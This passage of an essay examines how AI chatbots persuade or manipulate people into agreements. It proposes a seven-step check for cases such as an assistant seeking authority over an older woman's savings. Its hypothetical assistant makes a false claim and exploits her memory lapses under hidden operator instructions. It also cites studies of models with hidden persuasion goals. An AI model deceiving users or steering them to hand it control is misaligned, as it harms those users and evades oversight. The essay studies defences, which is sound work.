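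But falsehoods can persuade people in the same way as facts. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports the reverse of the 2024 result. In the 2025 study, supplying a lot of information was the most persuasive of eight strategies, but it reduced accuracy. About 81% of the models' claims were accurate overall. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when the researchers told it to use information, compared with 78% when they gave it another strategy.

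Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what would happen if a developer combined the most persuasive settings. Such a system would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation. Six or seven of them (nearly 30%) would be inaccurate, compared with about one in the average conversation they tested. The errors seem to be mostly a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

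The woman's assessor therefore needs to know what the chatbot told her about the operation. If the information was true, the assessor should not refuse her just because it strongly influenced her decision. If it was false, she may not have given informed consent, even if nobody meant to mislead her.

### What a recording can show

When a prospective donor has discussed the decision with a chatbot, the conversation already exists as text. With her permission, an assessor could read all of it and see when the idea of donating first appeared. Clinics have no comparable evidence about families, because a threat made at home usually leaves no record.

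A recording is most useful for checking facts. In the 2025 study, an AI system's accuracy ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84), so using AI to check even a long conversation would not take much staff time.

Manipulation is harder to identify from a transcript. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency, in a model's conversations about public policy. The model used them in 30.3% of its replies when the researchers told it to and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. An assessor who counted such cues could easily misjudge how much a chatbot had influenced someone.

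The recording may also leave out the most important part, the system's instructions. Salvi and colleagues point out that these systems are hard to audit without access to their objectives and logs. A reader of one of their shopping conversations would see the chatbot's enthusiasm for a particular book, but not the instruction to promote it. The woman may also have used a second chatbot or deleted some of her conversations.

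### How each check fares

The evidence behind these verdicts is indirect, and better studies could change any of them.

| Check | Assumption it needs | Does the assumption hold for an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in private about pressure | The person knows about the pressure and will mention it once the persuader has gone | Fails. Most people whom a chatbot steered did not notice. |
| Asking how the idea first came up | The person remembers and has no reason to hide it | Probably holds. Few people have a reason to protect a chatbot. |
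| Looking for warning signs | Pressure shows in fear, dependence or a companion's behaviour | Weakens. Dependence may show in the conversations while the person seems content. |
| Asking again after an interval | The influence fades and nobody renews it | Weakens. Much of it fades over months, but the conversations can continue. |
| Second assessor | The persuader has influenced neither assessor, and they make different mistakes | Weakens if both read the same AI-written statement or use the same model. |
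| Donor advocate | An adviser with limited time can balance the persuader's influence | Weakens. The system has far more time and can supply far more claims. |
| General statement of unsuitability | The person wants to refuse but fears somebody's reaction | Fails. A persuaded person may have no wish to refuse. |
| Outside body | The file shows how the agreement came about | Holds if the body receives the whole conversation and the system's instructions. Weakens otherwise. |

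## Building a check on agreement an AI system obtained

A company or regulator could fix some of these weaknesses by changing who asks the person, when they ask and what they have read beforehand. Two existing proposals show where such a check is needed. One would have a chatbot explain an operation and take the patient's consent, and the other would have software decide whether somebody has the capacity to choose to end their life.

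### Chatbots that take consent for surgery

In many hospitals, the surgeon and patient first agree on an operation, and a junior doctor later explains the details and obtains a signature. Allen, Earp and colleagues (2023) ask in *Consent-GPT* whether a chatbot could do the junior doctor's part. They imagine a patient, Jane, who wants her fallopian tubes tied. In the weeks before surgery, she asks an app her questions. Her doctor receives a transcript, briefly confirms her consent on the day of surgery, and remains responsible for it.

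Junior doctors often take consent without knowing enough about the risks. Allen and colleagues cite a study of 281 trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology in which nearly 90% had done so. Chatbots may explain risks better. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial on coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries. Patients who could question GPT-3 understood the risks better than those who had only a doctor's explanation, and were about equally satisfied.

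Neither arrangement does much to check voluntariness. A junior doctor usually just asks whether the patient is willing to go ahead. Allen and colleagues would have the chatbot do the same and leave any fuller assessment to the surgeon. In their sample conversation, Jane writes that she is unsure about the operation but doesn't want to upset her partner. The chatbot tells her that the decision is hers and suggests a thorough discussion with him. If he is threatening her, that discussion could make things worse. The surgeon will learn of her remark only by reading the transcript, though a junior doctor might not have written it down at all.

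Critics replied that Allen and colleagues had seriously underestimated the interpersonal side of trust. *Large language models for surgical informed consent* raises the related concern that a chatbot's simulated empathy could affect patients' autonomy and trust.

*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (Allen, Hannikainen and colleagues, 2025) tested public opinion by showing 376 British adults the same conversation about gallbladder surgery, telling some that the patient had talked to a chatbot and others that it was a junior doctor or the surgeon. The share who strongly agreed that the consent was valid was 62.8% for the chatbot, 88.6% for the junior doctor and 86.3% for the surgeon. Participants preferred the doctors even though the patient had two weeks with the app and only ten minutes with either doctor, on the morning of surgery. The researchers assumed that a clinician would still judge voluntariness,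 so their results do not support leaving that judgment to a chatbot.

Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, would give the chatbot a larger role. It would help patients clarify their values, then write the doctor a report flagging any sign that the patient lacks capacity or is not acting freely. They suggest that more patients might refuse treatment, because refusing carries less social risk with a chatbot than with a doctor. That is plausible if the chatbot's operator has no stake in the answer. If the operator profits when patients agree, a doctor who starts from the chatbot's report will still look mainly at the concerns it flags.

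### The Sarco test

Philip Nitschke, an Australian campaigner, invented the Sarco, a capsule in which a person can end their own life. He says AI could one day replace psychiatrists in assessing the mental capacity of people who seek assisted dying (Farrant, 2026, *The inventor of the 'suicide pod' says AI should decide*). He has argued for decades that the right to die should belong to people, not doctors.

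proto.life's *Assisted Suicide, on Demand* (2022) describes the plan as an online program that asks questions, judges the person's capacity and issues a code to activate the capsule. In theory, the process would take less than a day. In a later version, passing the test switches the capsule on for up to 24 hours, after which the person has to start again (as reported in Gizmodo's *Controversial Swiss Suicide Pod Gets an AI-Powered Mental Fitness Upgrade*). The first person to use the capsule, in 2024, reportedly saw a psychiatrist instead.

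The proposed test assesses mental capacity, but a person can have full capacity and still be under pressure. Futurism reports that Nitschke thought of the test while designing a capsule for couples. A wife could answer every question correctly while going along with her husband's wish, and an online program might not detect that he was sitting beside her. The 24-hour limit makes sense because capacity can change, so an old result is poor evidence. But it also sets a deadline for a hesitant person, who would have more time to decide under a waiting period.

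### A procedure in seven steps

Suppose a retired woman with £120,000 in savings asks an AI assistant to explain a heating bill. In the second week the assistant points out, correctly, that another account would pay her three percentage points more interest. In the fourth week she mentions that she has been forgetting things. It replies that many people in her position hand over their finances, and falsely adds that her bank would refund any mistake. After six weeks she agrees to give it standing authority to move and invest all her savings without asking her. The company that operates the assistant earns commission on some of the investments.

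The procedure below is inferred from clinical practice. Allen and colleagues propose parts of it for surgery, but no source proposes all of it.

#### 1. Sort agreements by stakes and reversibility

Staff at the UK's Human Tissue Authority decide most living donation cases, and a panel decides certain riskier kinds. AI systems ask for agreement far more often than hospitals do, so they need a similar division between routine and riskier cases.

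| What the person agrees to | What could go wrong | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A weekly reminder | She finds it annoying and turns it off | None |
| One payment of £60 | She may lose £60 | An ordinary confirmation |
| Standing authority to spend up to £200 a month | She loses a limited sum before she notices | Steps 2, 3, 6 and 7 |
| Standing authority over all her savings | She may lose most of them for good | All seven steps |

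Figures from AI developers suggest that people stop paying attention if a system asks for approval too often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, can ask for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, one request per session was for a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

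Anthropic published these figures to support replacing the requests with an automated check. A high approval rate is also partly to be expected, since most commands are safe, and the testers had no projects of their own at risk. Even so, the figures are a good reason to ask people rarely, and about decisions that matter.

A bank or regulator should decide where each category begins, because the operator has an interest in setting the thresholds high. It should also add up smaller permissions, because ten modest ones can amount to control of an account.

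#### 2. Keep the full record

A British independent assessor has to give reasons for her conclusion so that somebody else can check them. Allen and colleagues propose a transcript for surgical consent. The woman's record should begin with the heating bill and include every notification the assistant sent her. It should also contain the operator's instructions to the assistant, which may not be apparent from the conversations.

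It is hard to decide how much of the six weeks of conversation an assessor may read. The messages will include private matters, but an assessor who searched only for those about money could miss the one about the woman's memory. She should decide whether to share her conversations, but the operator should have to hand over its instructions to the AI system even if she refuses.

#### 3. Have a person outside the AI's channel ask again

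Assessors meet living donors without their relatives and keep the recipient off any video call. The equivalent for the woman is a call from her bank, to the number it already has, while the assistant is switched off. The caller asks her to explain what she has agreed to and how the idea came up. A confirmation message in the assistant's app would not work, because the assistant could prepare her for it or help her answer.

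Her bank is convenient but not neutral, since it may want to keep her deposits. A public advice service would have less at stake, but would need a secure way to reach her.

#### 4. Impose an interval without contact

An operator can stop its assistant from contacting a user before a second interview, but a hospital cannot keep a father away from his son for the two weeks between interviews. In the persuasion studies, most of the effect of one conversation faded within a month, so 30 days without contact would be a reasonable starting point. Waiting would cost the woman about £300 in interest, unless she moved the money to the better account herself.

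The operator could block the assistant completely or only from discussing her savings. A complete block would be unfair if she relies on it to remember her medicines. A partial block is kinder but harder to enforce, because a conversation about her memory can also affect her decisions about money. Neither block would stop her from asking another company's chatbot.

#### 5. Use an independent assessor who has not read the system's summary

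This step combines the roles of the second assessor in assisted dying and the donor advocate. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson would have the doctor read the chatbot's report first and then talk to the patient about the gaps. That saves time, but when the operator gains from the agreement, the assessor should interview the woman first, write down a provisional finding, and only then read the full record and return with further questions.

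The assessor should ask the woman what the assistant could do with the money without her permission, and what would happen if it made a bad investment. The woman will probably say that her bank would refund the loss, and the assessor will then have found the false claim before opening the record.

If an operator pays the assessor and can hire or dismiss her, it has the same power over her as a transplant centre has over the donor advocate it employs. Operators could instead pay into a common fund that assigns assessors in rotation.

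#### 6. Offer a refusal whose reasons the system never learns

A general statement that a donor is unsuitable protects the donor from angry relatives. The risk with an AI assistant is not revenge but that it could use the woman's reasons to argue more effectively next time, and that the operator could train later versions on the arguments that overcame other people's doubts. The assistant should therefore receive only "not authorised", whether the woman or the assessor refused.

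A rule should also say when the assistant may raise the subject again. If it can ask the next morning, the refusal gives her little protection. It would be safer to ban it from asking for a year unless she brings the subject up herself. The assessor should tell her that she doesn't owe the assistant an explanation.

#### 7. Re-interview a random sample

Some months later, an interviewer with no link to the operator speaks to a random sample of people whose agreements passed the check. If 300 interviews found no problems, the rule of three would at best put the true rate of problems below about 1%. Unlike a kidney donor, the woman could still cancel the authority at this point and keep any remaining money.

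The operator and regulator need to agree beforehand on what counts as a failure. It should count if a person doesn't know that the authority is still in force, but not if they regret it after a fall in the stock market. The operator and regulator should also decide how many failures would stop the assistant from seeking new authorities.

### Deciding the savings case

Suppose the woman still wants to go ahead after 30 days. She likes the idea of earning more interest and understands what the authority allows, apart from the refund. The assessor first corrects her mistake about the refund and asks again. If she now refuses, the case ends.

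If she still agrees, the decision depends on the operator's instructions. If they told the assistant only to help users manage their money, the assessor can approve the authority, because the assistant gave her one good reason and one false one, and she has reconsidered without the false one. But if the instructions told it to look for signs of failing memory and use them to obtain control of savings, the assessor should refuse this agreement, however content the woman seems. She can make a new request once she knows about the instructions.

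The assessor can also suggest a more limited agreement. For example, the assistant might be allowed to move money only between the person's own accounts, with no power to invest it, and its authority might lapse after six months. Many agreements with AI systems can start with a trial period, unlike a kidney donation, which is permanent. The assessor should not require the limited version as a condition of approval merely because she thinks it wiser.

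### A measurement clinics cannot make

An operator can also measure how much its assistant influences people in general. The operator randomly divides users who might grant the authority into two groups. One group talks to the assistant about it, and the other receives a plain notice explaining what the authority allows, its risks and how to cancel. If 60% of the first group and 35% of the second agree, the 25-point difference is an estimate of the assistant's influence compared with the notice.

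Because people were assigned to the groups at random, about 35% of the first group would also have agreed after the notice. At least 25 of every 60 agreements therefore depended on the conversation. The true number may be higher, because the conversation may also have led some people to refuse who would have agreed after the notice. All three columns below fit the two percentages.

| Response, per 100 people | Conversation puts nobody off | It puts off 10 | It puts off 35 |
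|---|---|---|---|
| Agree either way | 35 | 25 | 0 |
| Agree only after the conversation | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Agree only after the notice | 0 | 10 | 35 |
| Refuse either way | 40 | 30 | 5 |

The first and third rows always add up to 35 and the first two add up to 60, so the second row is always 25 more than the third. Since the third cannot be negative, the second must be at least 25. Chance could shift the measured gap by about four points either way with 1,000 people in each group, and by about 13 with 100 in each.

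A transplant hospital can't run this check because it could never randomly assign families to pressure their relatives. An AI system's operator can run it easily, and users who receive the notice miss only an attempt to persuade them.

The 25-point difference shows influence, but not that any of the agreements is invalid. The notice may have been so dull that people ignored a service they would have valued, and the assistant may have explained it better. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson propose comparing the decisions of patients who use a chatbot with those of patients who don't. They also note that a difference would not show the decisions to be invalid, because patients' choices should differ if the chatbot helps them understand their options. The calculation also cannot identify which 25 people the conversation swayed.

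The absence of a gap would not show that the assistant did nothing wrong, either. It might have talked 20 people into agreeing and 20 others out of it, or misled people who would have agreed anyway.

A third group of users would help explain the gap if they talked to a version of the assistant that gives accurate information but isn't instructed to obtain the authority. If 57% of them agree, most of the effect probably comes from explanation. If only 37% do, the attempt to persuade is the likelier cause. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson suggest other measures, such as whether people remember the main facts, can explain their choice in terms of their own values, and stick with it when they reconsider.

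The operator could also put the first two groups through the interval and the interview. Suppose agreement then falls from 60% to 42% among those who talked to the assistant, and from 35% to 33% among those who read the notice. The gap between the groups would shrink from 25 points to 9, so the check would have removed most of the assistant's influence. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because some of the people who dropped out may have had good reasons for agreeing.

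### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits some kinds of manipulation outright. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

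- Somebody puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The result causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

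Breaking the ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban applies even if no human intended the manipulation, since a system can pick up such techniques from its training data. In this respect it is wider than the four conditions of Appelbaum and colleagues, which require intention. But it does not cover lawful persuasion, nor does it cover incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the ban means (European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025)).

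If the woman lived in the EU, her case would clearly meet the first condition. The false claim about refunds might count as deceptive, but an isolated error might not if the provider had warned users and built in safeguards. The comparison between conversation and notice shows that some people made a decision they would not otherwise have made, which bears on part of the third condition, but it doesn't show that anything impaired their ability to decide. The Commission counts financial loss as harm, and treats a victim's old age and the permanence of the damage as reasons to consider the harm significant.

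A regulator could therefore decide that the ban does not apply to the assistant, and the woman's assessor could still be right to refuse the authority, because the regulator is judging a product and the assessor is judging one person's agreement. The ban is more useful as a deterrent, especially if operators know that the record from step 2 could become evidence. Anyone affected can complain to the national authority that enforces the Act.

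### Whether assessors could keep up

Operators can control how many agreements their AI systems seek, which helps answer the objection that these systems will obtain far more than human assessors can examine. Hospitals have no such control over how many people's kidneys fail. Suppose an assistant has a million users and 1% of them a year agree to something in the highest category, such as giving it control of their savings. At two hours each, the 10,000 assessments would take 20,000 hours, the work of about 13 full-time assessors. A company of that size could pay for them. If 20% of users agreed, the company would need more than 260 assessors and might decide to seek fewer such agreements.

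Software could do some of the checking. In Anthropic's study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and human testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so a hurried person approving requests behind an automated check adds very little. But a dangerous command is much easier to define than a manipulated agreement, and nobody has a reliable set of manipulated agreements on which to train or test a detector. Automated screening could reasonably be used to pick out extra cases for interview from the lower categories, but everyone in the highest category should still be interviewed.

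Random re-interviews remain affordable at any scale, because 300 interviews give the same upper limit on the estimated failure rate for ten thousand agreements as for ten million. But they do little for people outside the sample. A 1% failure rate among ten million agreements would still affect 100,000 people.

### Whether the checks are paternalistic

The woman is a competent adult, and it is her money. She may reasonably resent a month's delay and a stranger's questions about a decision she has already made. The delay will also lead some people to give up on a service that would have helped them.

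The law in England and Wales already requires a similar check when people give such power to another person. When someone makes a lasting power of attorney, an independent person must certify that nobody is using undue pressure to bring it about. A check on an AI system's authority over somebody's savings would extend this precaution to AI systems.

The objection is stronger against an assessor who would refuse a willing and informed person for her own good, as about half of the donor advocates in the American survey would have. The rules should let an assessor refuse only if the person was manipulated or pressured, or does not understand the agreement, and should provide an appeal. The size of the authority should trigger the check, whatever the user's age, since singling out older people would insult many who manage their money well. The woman could ask to skip the interval, but only in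 a conversation with a human, because otherwise the assistant could persuade her to waive it.

### A lasting wish that the system created

Over six weeks, the assistant may have given the woman a real and lasting wish to stop managing her money. She would repeat it after 30 days and defend it in the interview, and a year later she might be glad of it. She would also do well on two of the measures that Allen, Levy and Wilkinson suggest, because her decision is stable and she can explain it in terms of her own values.

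This objection is largely correct. The procedure can catch false claims, hidden instructions and wishes that fade, but it cannot reliably catch a stable wish that the system produced with accurate information. It isn't obvious that the procedure should catch such a wish, since teachers and friends also give people lasting wishes, and Allen, Levy and Wilkinson note that people often form their values in the course of choosing.

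An assessor can still tell the woman what the assistant's instructions were and how many people agreed after reading only the notice, and then ask whether she wants to go ahead. If she does, her agreement is better informed than before. But the book-buying experiment suggests that few people change their minds when they learn that a chatbot was steering them, so her agreement is only moderate evidence that the wish is her own.

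Restricting what the system may try to obtain is a better way to handle the remaining risk. A regulator could forbid assistants to seek authority for themselves or their operators, while leaving users free to offer it. The woman could still hand over her savings, but she would have to raise the idea herself, and the record would show whether she had.
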